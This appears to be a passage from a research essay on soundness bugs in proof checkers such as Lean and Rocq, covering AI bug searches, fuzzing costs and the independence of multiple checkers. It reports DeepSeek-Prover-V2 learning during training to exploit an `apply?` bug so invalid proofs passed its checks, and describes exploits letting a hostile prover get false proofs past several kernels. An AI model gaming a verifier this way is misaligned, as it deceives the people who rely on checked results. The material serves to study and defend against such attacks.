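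If people find and fix bugs faster than they add new ones, the rate of discovery should eventually fall. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla looked for this decline in a public database of security vulnerabilities. He found no clear decline in any of the four programs he examined: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities each. He also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and found a convincing decline only for those from 1999.

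When all 1,391 usable vulnerabilities were pooled, the rate of discovery did fall, with a half-life of about 2.5 years. Rescorla considered this the most optimistic reading, because pooling made depletion look faster than it was. He could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. If the supply of bugs is large enough to keep the rate constant, two people searching separately will rarely find the same bug, so fixing one does little to reduce what an attacker can find.

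Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, thought the database too imprecise about when bugs entered the code. They instead traced each vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, through the history of its source code. Over seven and a half years and fifteen versions, they counted 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which had been there from the start. People reported 58 of these older vulnerabilities in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of the 87.

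They then fitted seven statistical models, only one of which passed their tests. That model estimated that 67.6% of the original vulnerabilities had been found, which would leave about 40. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, though developers weren't necessarily writing safer code.

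The OpenBSD studies are the better evidence that old code improves, because they date the bugs more carefully and cover a longer period. But neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how much effort went into looking for bugs. The rate of discovery may fall because fewer bugs remain or because fewer people are looking, and it may stay steady if people search harder as the bugs run out.

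A kernel of a few thousand lines can hold only so many bugs, and its developers can stop adding code. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a program's bugs as a pool that grows with new code and shrinks with discovery and simplification. If no new bugs enter, faster AI search eventually empties the pool, but otherwise the pressure to fix bugs can last indefinitely. Coq is an example of the second case, because its new features kept bringing new bugs.

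Kernels have too few known bugs for the statistics to be useful. Rescorla couldn't find a trend in a program with 111 vulnerabilities, so five or ten known bugs in a kernel won't show one. Estimating from code size doesn't work either. At the rate for OpenBSD's original code, 8.6 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, a 5,000-line kernel would have 0.04. Ozment and Schechter also mention a common estimate of 3 to 6 defects of any kind per thousand lines of well-written code, which would give 15 to 30. Neither rate was meant for soundness bugs, and the two results differ by a factor of several hundred.

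### The cost of the next bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked how much more a searcher finds with more computing power. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated the largest configurations from the recorded campaigns instead of running them directly. To simulate twice as many machines, they halved all the recorded times, assuming that the machines shared their discoveries without overhead.

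Doubling the number of machines halves the time it takes to find the same bugs. With 512 machines, the time to find the same vulnerabilities in Google's set of 25 test programs fell from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. But each additional new bug required multiplying the number of machines, so finding new bugs at a steady rate required exponential growth in computing power.

The detection model explains why. If each input has probability p of triggering a particular bug, the chance of finding that bug stays close to zero until the number of inputs approaches 1/p, then climbs quickly towards certainty. Suppose there are as many bugs with p between one in a thousand and one in two thousand as between one in a million and one in two million, and likewise for every other halving of p. Each doubling of the inputs then reveals roughly the same number of new bugs.

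This would help defenders if attackers had only fuzzers. In one of Böhme and Falk's hypothetical cases, Google fuzzes its software on 2.5 million machines for a month and fixes the five critical bugs it finds. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer on 5 million machines for a month has at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug.

A proof kernel may not fit this pattern, because the exponential growth in effort depends on having many bugs, some much rarer than others. If only one bug is left, doubling the number of machines roughly doubles the chance of finding it, as long as that chance is small. A fuzzer might run on a small kernel for months without finding anything, then find a serious bug that nobody could have inferred from the earlier results.

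The result need not apply to a searcher that reads code, because it doesn't have to wait for a lucky input. In a reply that Böhme and Falk print, the security researcher Cornelius Aschermann objected that the difficulty of a bug isn't fixed, and that a fuzzer with better methods can reduce the work of finding it by orders of magnitude. Reading the code can reduce that work further. *SWE-Test* (2026) recounts how an AI agent found a 16-year-old vulnerability in the media library FFmpeg, on a line that fuzzers had run more than five million times but never under the conditions that made it fail.

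Researchers have only begun to measure how hard bugs are to find by reading code. *SWE-Test* ran five AI configurations for 12 hours each. They made 18 detections of 13 different bugs in six programs, so at least 8 of those bugs were found by only one configuration. By the Good-Turing formula, the next detection by a similar searcher would have had at least a 44% chance of being a new bug, so these programs were far from running out of undiscovered bugs.

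*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gives a cost curve for finding bugs in an operating system's kernel. The best of seven models found 51 bugs for the first $1,500 and 116 in total for $4,300, so the cost per bug rose fairly gently, from about $29 for the first 51 to $43 for the next 65. Two points can't show where the curve becomes steep, and Windows is so much larger than a proof kernel that its easy bugs should take longer to run out. Even in this controlled experiment, the number of functions a model inspected, a natural measure of effort, had almost no correlation with the number of bugs it found.

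Falling prices also make any estimate based on past effort less reliable. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI vulnerability research, projects that the cost of finding bugs will soon be falling 4.7-fold a year. Even if every new bug required twice the computing power of the last, that fall in cost would let a searcher with a fixed budget cover just over two such doublings a year.

Defenders may be finding different bugs from the ones a stronger attacker would use. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), three models received the files containing six bugs linked to Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Newer models would probably do better, but a superhuman prover could have a similar lead over them. A search can also find few bugs because it ended early. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), an older model,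 Qwen2.5-72B, found 91% of the vulnerabilities in C files with one each, but only 39% in files with nine.

Better records of bug searches would help. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) asks those who publish AI-found bugs to include the number of runs, the cost of the failed ones, and the number of candidates before and after removing duplicates. A kernel's developers could freeze one version, have several unrelated AI systems search it, and record every find, including repeats. The overlap would give only a rough minimum for the number of bugs that searchers of that strength had not yet found, because such searchers tend to miss the same bugs. In HoF-Bench, forty runs by ten models with the same background information missed 11 of the 95 vulnerabilities, and the researchers knew about those 11 only because they had started from a list of known vulnerabilities.

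## The first AI searches, 2025 to March 2026

In April 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs. At least three of its proofs were invalid, although DeepSeek's checks had passed them. Nobody had asked the model to look for bugs. It probably came across one during reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

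### How DeepSeek's prover got past its checks

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that wrote 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 theorems in each round of training. A proof earned 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise, and training favoured proofs that scored higher than others for the same theorem. If 31 attempts failed and one passed because of a bug, training would favour that one just as it would a valid proof.

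DeepSeek trained a large model with 671 billion parameters and a small one with 7 billion. The large model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a North American university competition. The small model appeared to solve 13 that the large one had missed, using a mode in which it writes no reasoning before the proof. It solved 23 problems in that mode but only 11 when it reasoned first, and the large model solved 16 without reasoning. Ren and colleagues presented this as "skill discovery". They had noticed that the small model often used Lean's functions for cardinals, which measure the size of finite and infinite sets, and thought it had learned a technique for solving counting problems.

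Readers became suspicious within a day. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Wang Jingting pointed out that two proofs in the paper's appendix used the tactic `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. This tactic searches the library for a theorem that fits the current goal and is meant for people still working on a proof. If it finds none that proves the goal, it lists suggestions and fills the gap with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean normally warns that the theorem uses `sorry`, but the version DeepSeek used, 4.9.0, gave no such warning for these proofs.

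Zhu (2025) worked out why in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*. One kind of placeholder in Lean marks a spot where the user has already seen an error, so Lean suppresses further messages about it. `apply?` inserted this kind without reporting any error. The cardinal functions then introduced a universe level that the theorem's statement didn't mention. This error made Lean stop processing the theorem, but the placeholder suppressed the error message. Lean stopped before the stage that warns about `sorry`. It therefore printed neither an error nor a warning, and never sent the theorem to the kernel.

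Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, called this a bad user-interface bug but not a soundness bug. Anyone who tried to use the "theorem" in another proof would have found that it didn't exist.

DeepSeek's pipeline had left out the step of confirming that Lean had accepted a theorem with the right name. Huajian Xin, who had worked on the previous version of the prover, said that it relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one probably did the same. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, went through the other checks DeepSeek could have used:

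- Compiling the whole project would have raised no alarm.
- The tool lean4checker, which sends compiled declarations through the kernel again, would also have passed the proofs, because there was no declaration to recheck.
- Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms would have caught them, but only by complaining that the theorem didn't exist.

A program that Lewis had written to grade students' homework caught the problem too. It reported that the declaration was missing from the submission.

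Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, suggest that Comparator does not address this bug. That seems too pessimistic, because Comparator looks for the theorem in an exported file and should detect that it is missing. SafeVerify, an older tool that also compares a submission with a trusted statement, rejected one of the bad proofs for that reason.

The effect on DeepSeek's headline results was small. Volunteers found only one proof that relied on the bug among the 439 DeepSeek had published for miniF2F, another set of competition problems. George Tsoukalas of PutnamBench ran the large model's 49 proofs through SafeVerify, and all passed. He still lowered the score to 47, because two of the formal statements were much easier than the original problems.

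DeepSeek later revised its paper to acknowledge that the small model had used the bug on several Putnam problems, and added that the large model's outputs did not show this behaviour. SafeVerify's developer, who posts as GasStationManager, doubted the claim about the large model. The bad miniF2F proof was no longer in DeepSeek's published files, and the large model's score in the matching category had dropped from 18 to 17. The large model had therefore probably used the bug at least once.

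The small model still used `apply?` after Lean was repaired. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another of its Putnam proofs, which tries several tactics and falls back on `apply?` when they fail. The proof passed a scan of its source for the word `sorry`, but this time the list of axioms revealed the gap. When the researchers removed the `apply?` step, the proof no longer compiled.

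### Whether the model meant to cheat

Zhu thought from the start that the model had used `apply?` to cheat DeepSeek's pipeline, but he first dismissed the accompanying universe-level problem as a coincidence. He changed his mind when he found that the cardinal functions, which the small model had used "completely out of the blue", helped to trigger the bug. The trick needed both these functions and `apply?`. *LeanTree* (2025) likewise suggests that the small model beat the large one on problems about cardinals because it had learned to exploit `apply?`.

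None of this shows intent, because trial and error is enough to explain it. An attempt that happens to combine the two ingredients earns a reward, which makes similar attempts more likely. In *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025), Rute pointed out that nobody in the discussion had seen the model's reasoning, and that the step might have looked legitimate to it. For the Putnam proofs there may be no reasoning to see, since the small model ran in the mode that omits it. The benchmark also presented its problems as true, so the model wasn't trying to get a false statement accepted.

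How a model finds a bug in the checker matters for predicting what a stronger prover could do, even though the resulting invalid proof is equally useless in each case. A model that learns by trial and error finds bugs much as a fuzzer does, whereas one that sets out to break the checker can read its source code.

GasStationManager expected a constant arms race between provers and checkers. One proposal was to mix false theorems into the training problems, so that a "proof" of one would reveal a faulty checker. Rute objected that a model may not seriously attempt an obviously false statement. GasStationManager also worried that discarding every model caught this way might leave developers with models that had learned to avoid the traps.

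Rute was more hopeful about prevention. In May 2025 he expected good shared standards to end most such incidents, unless a model found something ingenious, such as a real kernel bug. On 28 December Rute (2025) still described AI exploitation of Lean's quirks as rare.

Past kernel bugs could not have predicted the DeepSeek episode, because the kernel worked correctly. DeepSeek had treated the absence of an error message as acceptance of the proof.

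### A malformed number

A week after Rute's remark, a person found a way to get the kernel itself to accept an invalid proof. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed both lean4checker and SafeVerify. Lean listed only one axiom for the proof, and it was one of the three standard ones.

The kernel's fast arithmetic routines assume that every natural number they receive is valid, but the kernel didn't check this. Hanson used a metaprogram to send the kernel a declaration containing an object that was labelled as a natural number but wasn't one. When the kernel compared this object with an ordinary number, it gave contradictory answers.

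Both tools that failed loaded Lean's compiled files, which preserved the malformed object exactly. Comparator first writes everything out as text, which turned the object into an ordinary number, so the proof no longer worked.

Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, had designed it to treat compiled files as hostile for this reason, though he had expected an attack to need a cleverer trick with memory. He thought numbers were incidental, because the kernel depends on Lean's normal operations having built everything it receives. Checking this at every step would be impractical. He thought it was acceptable to design everyday Lean for well-meaning users, and that anyone facing a hostile one should use a separate checker. He suspected that similar tricks would work on Rocq.

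GasStationManager agreed that Comparator's approach was safer, but thought that a kernel with its own fast arithmetic ought to make that arithmetic robust. He closed the hole in SafeVerify less than six hours after Hanson's post. A site that offered bounties for Lean proofs had been vulnerable too, but it was using play money because its creator didn't yet trust the checking.

Seven months earlier, SafeVerify had cleared DeepSeek's 49 Putnam proofs. Hanson's trick gives little reason to doubt those proofs, since Tsoukalas had also read them alongside the informal solutions. But the trick shows how much a clean result depends on what people have thought of trying. Hanson said he found it partly by thinking about simpler tricks that used `native_decide`, the tactic that trusts compiled code.

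Known weaknesses were a fairly good guide here. The Lean 4 bug of 2022 was also in fast arithmetic, where multiplication gave a wrong answer for valid numbers. Studying the whole feature because of that bug would have meant looking in the right place, but testing the fast routines against their definitions on valid numbers would have missed Hanson's trick.

### Seven proofs of False in Rocq

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used AI to search for kernel bugs deliberately. He ran Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, in teams of agents that worked on the problem together. He gave them lists of past bugs and tips from experts. They produced proofs of False in three of the four checkers:

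| Checker | Proofs of False |
|---|---|
| Rocq | 7 |
| Lean's official kernel | 0, but 4 lesser bugs |
| nanoda | 2 |
| lean4lean | 1 |

Stérin's agents found seven years' worth of critical bugs in Rocq by the old rule of thumb of about one a year. The developers' file gives a higher rate of about four a year between 2014 and 2024, and at that rate the agents found a little under two years' worth. Both comparisons are slightly unfair to the agents, because the file also includes bugs that nobody has turned into a proof of False.

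Someone forecasting from the old rate in early 2026 would have expected at most one or two new bugs in the next few months. The list of past bugs was more useful as a starting point for a search than for forecasting.

All seven proofs of False were in Rocq's official kernel and none were in Lean's, which may suggest that Lean's kernel is much safer. The result fits the two designs, since Rocq's kernel has a guard checker, a module system and compiled evaluators that Lean's lacks. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If each proof had been equally likely to turn up in either kernel, the probability of all seven being in Rocq's would have been 1 in 128.

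But the agents had more precise tips for Rocq than for the other kernel, so the two searches were not equal. A good tip can save most of the work of finding a bug by narrowing the search to a few hundred lines and a particular kind of mistake. Rocq's long public record may therefore have made it easier to attack as well as more thoroughly examined. A fairer comparison would give each search equally detailed tips and the same budget, and would include runs without tips to measure how much they helped.

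Claude also dismissed as harmless some bugs that experts later exploited. Finding a mistake in a kernel and turning it into a proof of False are different skills, and Rocq's developers had several times found a critical bug behind a report that looked harmless. Counting only proofs of False therefore understates what the search found, and the label "lesser" for the four bugs in Lean's official kernel is provisional. A prover much better at mathematics than Claude Opus 4.6 would presumably also be better at turning mistakes into proofs of False, even if it found exactly the same mistakes.

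Lean's simpler logic may not fully explain its good showing, because nanoda and lean4lean check the same logic as the official kernel and both accepted a proof of False. The bug in lean4lean is especially informative because that program follows the official kernel's code so closely. The official kernel did not accept the same proof, so the two programs must differ at that point.

These three bugs also didn't give a prover a way to fool a careful user, because the agents had found no proof of False in the official kernel. But the bugs showed that the extra checkers, like other ordinary programs, could be wrong.

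### De Moura's reading of the record

On 16 March 2026 de Moura concluded from Lean 4's history that the kernel's soundness bugs had been in extension layers, not core type checking, that the developers had fixed each one within 24 hours, and that at least one independent kernel had caught each one. This record is encouraging, but relying on it to continue is a prediction that later bugs could prove wrong.

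The claim about location is plausible. The extension layers presumably include the features that Lean 4 added for speed or convenience, such as fast arithmetic and nested inductive types. The multiplication bug of 2022 fits the claim, as does Hanson's trick if it counts as a kernel bug. A proof of False that used only the core rules would be strong evidence against the claim. For the test to be fair, someone would have to list the extension layers in advance, because it is easy to call code an extension after it has failed.

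The 24 hours start only when somebody reports the bug, and a repair protects only people who install it. DeepSeek's version of the `apply?` trick stopped working in Lean 4.13, apparently as a side effect of other changes, but DeepSeek was still using 4.9.0. Lean had reached version 4.19 by the time anyone noticed the bad proofs. Zhu then found a variant that worked in current versions, and the developers fixed it within three days. This was a front-end bug, so it doesn't contradict de Moura.

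The claim about independent kernels matters most to a careful user. It is weaker than it may sound, because a bug counts as caught if any one of the other kernels rejects the bad proof. Somebody who runs only one extra checker is protected only if that checker rejects the proof. A stronger claim would name the checkers in advance and predict that no false theorem will get past all of them. In July 2026 a bug in nested inductive types tested de Moura's pattern.

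## July 2026: a false disproof that passed two checkers

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you keep applying a simple rule. The rule is to halve the number if it is even, and otherwise to multiply it by three and add one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist who has worked on verified proof checkers, published what appeared to be a Lean proof, produced with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean listed no axioms for it. Both the official kernel and nanoda accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, who does research on programming languages, reduced it to a short proof of False and reported a bug in the kernel. Kumar's proof is therefore not evidence either way about the conjecture, since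 anyone could have used the same bug to prove it true.

### The part the kernel didn't check

The bug was in the kernel's support for nested inductive types, such as trees whose nodes hold lists of trees. Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, defines a harmless one like this:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

The kernel's basic rules don't cover such types, so the kernel makes a copy of the list type, `ListTree`, that can hold only trees. A `ListTree` is either empty or a tree followed by another `ListTree`, and each node of a `Tree` now holds a `ListTree`. The kernel checks these two simpler definitions together and then translates the result back, so that users see `List Tree` again.

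Now suppose the list type had a second parameter, a number used only as a label, and the tree used `LabelledList Tree 7`. If no constructor of `LabelledList` uses the label, the special copy omits the 7. Lean's developers call such a parameter a phantom parameter. The kernel checked only the copy, not the original definition, so a prover could replace the 7 with a nonsensical expression. The kernel then added the original definition, including that expression, to its accepted declarations, and later steps relied on it.

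Honest users never ran into this because the elaborator checks phantom parameters before the kernel receives the definition. To trigger the bug, a prover had to send the definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the elaborator. De Moura stresses that Lean's logic forbids such terms, so the fault was in the program, not the theory behind it.

### Why nanoda accepted the same proof

Nanoda did check phantom parameters. Its bug concerned projections, which take one value out of a structure that bundles several. A Point structure, for example, has one projection for the x coordinate and another for the y coordinate. In the language that Lean's kernels read, a projection records the name of the structure, the position of the field and the value to take it from. Nanoda didn't verify the name, so it could accept a Point projection applied to something that was not a Point.

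Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda had a fix about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof put a malformed projection of this kind in a phantom parameter:

| Checker | Does it check the phantom parameter? | Does it notice the malformed projection? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel before the fix | No | No | Accepts |
| lean4lean at the time | No | No | Accepts |
| Week-old nanoda | Yes | No | Accepts |
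| Up-to-date nanoda | Yes | Yes | Rejects |

Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported the kernel's code for inductive types. He had acknowledged reasons not to use Lean for a truly independent verifier in 2024. Lean Kernel Arena's page on lean4lean describes it as "not really an independent implementation".

The Collatz bug fits de Moura's March summary of the record. Support for nested types is an extension layer, the fix took an hour, and an independent kernel, the up-to-date nanoda, rejected the proof. But nanoda's own fix was only about four days old when Kumar published. Before that fix, the newest versions of the official kernel, lean4lean and nanoda could all have accepted the same false proof. Anyone who relied on those three checkers was exposed, and nobody knew it until after nanoda was fixed.

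### Two accounts of the cause

In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, a warning sent to a public mailing list on 2 August, the security researcher Brossard (2026) wrote that the kernel didn't check whether projections in nested types named the right structure, and that a hash collision completed the attack. A hash is a short number that a program computes from an expression to make comparisons fast, and a collision occurs when different expressions get the same number. In his postmortem from the day before, de Moura blamed the unchecked parameter, didn't mention hashes, and discussed projections only in connection with nanoda.

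They were describing the same attack, in which a malformed projection got past the kernel through an unchecked parameter. The repair supports de Moura's account of the cause. Once the kernel checked phantom parameters, it rejected the proof, so its ordinary checks must have been able to detect the bad projection. Lean Kernel Arena's test *nested-unused-param*, based on the Collatz case, likewise treats the projection as "merely the payload". VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists both missing checks. According to VulnCheck, the hash collision got around the kernel's store of earlier results to reach the flaw, but did not cause it.

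Brossard was right that projections needed attention. Version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, made the kernel compare structure names whenever it compares two projections. But he was wrong that no stable release contained the fix, because version 4.32.2, dated 28 July, had it. He was also wrong that the case showed rechecking with an independent program was insufficient against this flaw, because Nanoda never had it. The old version of Nanoda failed because of a different flaw.

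Version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts the Arena's test, an export file of about 60 kilobytes, without running any of the attacker's code. This is why Lean's release note for version 4.32.2 also warned Comparator users. Brossard and VulnCheck both wrote that an attacker must get a metaprogram to run on the victim's computer, for example in a malicious project that the victim builds, which describes Brossard's demonstration but understates the bug.

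Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) shows that the bug entered the public catalogue of security flaws on 20 August, 23 days after the fix. Anyone who waited for that entry before updating would have been exposed for those 23 days unnecessarily.

### Was the timing a coincidence?

A proof that needed both bugs appeared only days after nanoda's repair. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. If it had, it needed only to find the bug in the official kernel and combine it with nanoda's. Breitner suggested instead that models strong enough to find this bug had recently become available, so several people came across such bugs at about the same time.

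Later events fit Breitner's explanation. Within days, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel. But this is weak evidence about the original timing, because the Collatz case had already given people a reason to look. The explanations are also compatible, since a strong model can read bug reports too.

If the model needed the report, developers could have made the attack harder by keeping the report private until users had updated. Secrecy would not have helped if the model found both bugs on its own. The model's logs and the date of its training data could help settle which happened.

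### Programs that fail together

In a talk in June, Lean's developers (2026) said that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. In the Collatz case, the official kernel and the old nanoda agreed, and both were wrong. Engineers have debated for decades how often separately written programs should be expected to fail together, because some safety-critical systems run several of them and take a vote.

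Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The teams worked from the same specification but didn't cooperate. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs.

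On average, the programs failed on about 0.07% of the inputs, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, there would have been only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained how this can happen in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. They gave every input a difficulty, which is the probability that a randomly chosen version will fail on it. If two teams work separately, the probability that both programs fail on a random input is:

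(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the rate at which both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest are so easy that nobody fails on them. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. If their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in a million, but they actually both fail on one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times as many. This happens even though the teams never influenced each other, because they found the same inputs hard.

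*Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends this to teams that deliberately use different methods. Inputs that are hard with one method may be easy with another, so the programs can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is the best theoretical argument for writing new checkers with unfamiliar designs instead of porting an old one.

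Two programs can also fail on the same input because of different mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults behind the shared failures in *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* and found that some programmers had made equivalent errors. Others had made apparently unrelated errors that still caused failures on the same special cases, much as the errors in the kernel and nanoda did. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson also doubted that using different programming languages would help much.

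### When the prover chooses the input

These results concern random inputs, but a hostile prover chooses its own. Its success depends on whether a file exists that would fool every checker at once and how hard that file is to find, however rarely a random file would do so.

Having one bug per checker isn't enough by itself, because every checker has to accept the whole file. If a prover put two bad definitions in the same file, each aimed at a different checker, each checker would reject the definition meant for the other.

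A skipped check makes it much easier for one proof to fool both checkers. The official kernel would accept anything in a phantom parameter, so that parameter in Kumar's proof could hold whatever fooled nanoda. If instead one checker had an arithmetic bug and the other mishandled universes, a prover would need a more ingenious construction, which might not exist.

Suppose a prover has a 30% chance of finding a usable bug in any given checker and can always combine the bugs it finds. With five independent checkers, the chance that it defeats all of them is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. Now add a 2% chance that all five share a flaw the prover can use, for example because their authors misunderstood the same rule. The total becomes:

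0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3^5 ≈ 2.2%

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw. Doubling the number of checkers to ten would reduce the risk only to 2.0%, whereas halving the chance of a shared flaw would reduce it to about 1.2%. If two of the five checkers were exact copies of a third, there would be only three distinct checkers, and the risk would be 2.7% even without a shared flaw.

The 30% is also an assumption, and it depends on the prover. At 90% per checker, which may be closer to what a superhuman prover could manage, the chance of defeating five independent checkers is 59%. Uncertainty about the prover's strength also raises the risk. If the chance per checker is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, it still averages 30%, but the chance of defeating all five is about 1.6% instead of 0.24%. This is Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, except that the prover's strength varies instead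 of the input's difficulty.

In practice some bugs won't combine, which lowers all these figures, but we can't tell from the known bugs by how much. The false disproof of Collatz shows that one combination was possible, but failed attempts to combine two bugs leave no public record.

### Has an external checker ever caught anything?

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Paulson compared the proof terms that Lean stores for external checkers to a spare car that someone tows everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work either when the main car breaks down. As far as he knew, no external checker had ever caught an error the kernel had missed. He would prefer smaller kernels.

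De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, doesn't mention Paulson, but it describes what looks like a set of counterexamples. De Moura reported that Nanoda had caught all the further mistakes that Selsam found. Those mistakes led to six changes in the official kernel. The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) classify three of the changes as fixes for soundness bugs, one as a fix for a possible soundness bug, and two as fixes for less serious problems.

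Only one of the six bugs could fool someone using Comparator with the official kernel alone. The kernel failed to recognize that certain complicated universe levels could be Prop, the level at which statements live. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as equal, so the kernel must restrict what a user can extract from a proof. Anyone who also ran nanoda was safe from this bug.

Two later tests in the Lean Kernel Arena add to de Moura's case. The first, *proj-of-stuck-prop*, contains a false proof that several official versions of Lean accepted, including 4.33.0. The kernel failed to detect that a type was a statement, so the proof could extract data from it. Other kernels rejected the file. The official kernel also accepted a false proof in the second test, *rec-missing-ih*, but kernels that derived the recursion rule independently rejected it. Both proofs relied on hash collisions,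 as Kumar's had.

These cases don't quite contradict Paulson, who was asking for a case in which a checker had alerted people to an error. Selsam found the errors by searching for them, and nanoda then turned out to handle them correctly. Tassi's 2014 discovery with Coq's own checker, coqchk, comes closer to what Paulson wanted.

De Moura's evidence is more relevant to the threat from a hostile prover, because a checker stops an attack by rejecting the bad file, and nanoda would have rejected it. Paulson's version better measures how useful external checkers have been to ordinary mathematicians, who seldom give the kernel anything that would make two checkers disagree. The lack of past alarms therefore doesn't show that the checkers can't stop an attack.

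We also can't conclude from Selsam's bugs that nanoda catches nearly everything, because he was looking for mistakes in the official kernel. A prover trying to defeat both checkers would discard bugs that nanoda caught and keep searching for ones it could combine. The false Collatz disproof is a single example of such an attack, and the old version of nanoda accepted it.

### Thirty-six entries, but how many independent checkers?

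The Lean Kernel Arena, which Breitner announced in January 2026, runs checkers on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. In February, *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026) reported five checkers, three of them complete (the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean). The arena now has 36 entries in 14 programming languages, including COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX.

The Arena has 97 invalid proofs that every checker should reject:

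| Result on the 97 invalid proofs | Entries |
|---|---|
| Rejects all of them | 15 |
| Accepts none, but can't process some | 12 |
| Accepts at least one | 9 |

The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean are all in the top row. One experimental entry, metalean-fast, still accepts the test based on the Collatz case.

There are fewer separate designs than entries. Some entries, such as kefir and kefir-wasm, are different builds of the same version of the same code. Others, such as tenet, tenet-hs and tenet-jvm, appear to be versions of one checker in different languages. Counting each such family once reduces the total from 36 to 28 and the top row from 15 to 12. Lean4lean derives from the official kernel, so the top row has at most 11 separate designs.

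There may be even fewer independent checkers, because the Arena doesn't record every checker's ancestry. Mathgraph and sokonanoda take 87.4 and 87.9 seconds to check Mathlib, and their times are also close on most other tests, which suggests shared code. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, an earlier entry, sonanoda, was a fork of nanoda, meaning that its developer started from a copy of nanoda's code. By contrast, Lean Kernel Arena describes nanoda as independent of the official kernel and a small checker called mini as written from scratch, though mini can't process 21 of the invalid proofs.

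The checkers' mistakes also overlap far more than chance would explain. The nine entries in the bottom row accept invalid proofs 29 times in total, and 16 of those mistakes are on five tests of nested inductive types. Six entries accept the same invalid proof. There are 23 cases in which two entries from different families accept the same invalid proof, compared with the three or four expected if each entry made its mistakes at random, at its own rate.

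Knight and Leveson found a similar excess, but the Arena isn't a random sample. Many of its tests are simple exercises that nearly every entry passes, while others come from known bugs. Most of the nine entries are also less mature than nanoda. The overlap is still useful evidence that nested types are hard for many authors, not only for the people who wrote the official kernel.

A perfect score gives limited reassurance too, because developers can see the tests and fix their checkers to pass them. It shows that a checker resists the attacks people have already thought of. In early July, no test would have revealed that the official kernel and nanoda could both accept the Collatz proof.

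Shared tests and the lack of a written standard may both create shared blind spots. In February Breitner noted that it was unclear what external checkers should conform to, and asked whether the official kernel's behaviour should count as the specification, odd cases included. After Kumar's proof, Arthur Adjedj pointed out a related case that the first repair had missed, in which a parameter has the right type but doesn't behave as a parameter should. The official kernel now rejects this case, but Nanoda and lean4lean accept it, and Lean Kernel Arena's test *nested-nonuniform-param* allows either answer.

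When the Arena opened, nanoda accepted a kind of declaration that the official kernel rejected. Breitner agreed that nobody could use it to prove False, but thought checkers should probably match in such details because there was little else to serve as a specification. Bailey added the missing check within half an hour. That change only made nanoda stricter, but an author who settles every unclear case by copying the official kernel will sometimes copy a mistake.

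## The AI bug hunt of summer 2026 compared with the earlier record

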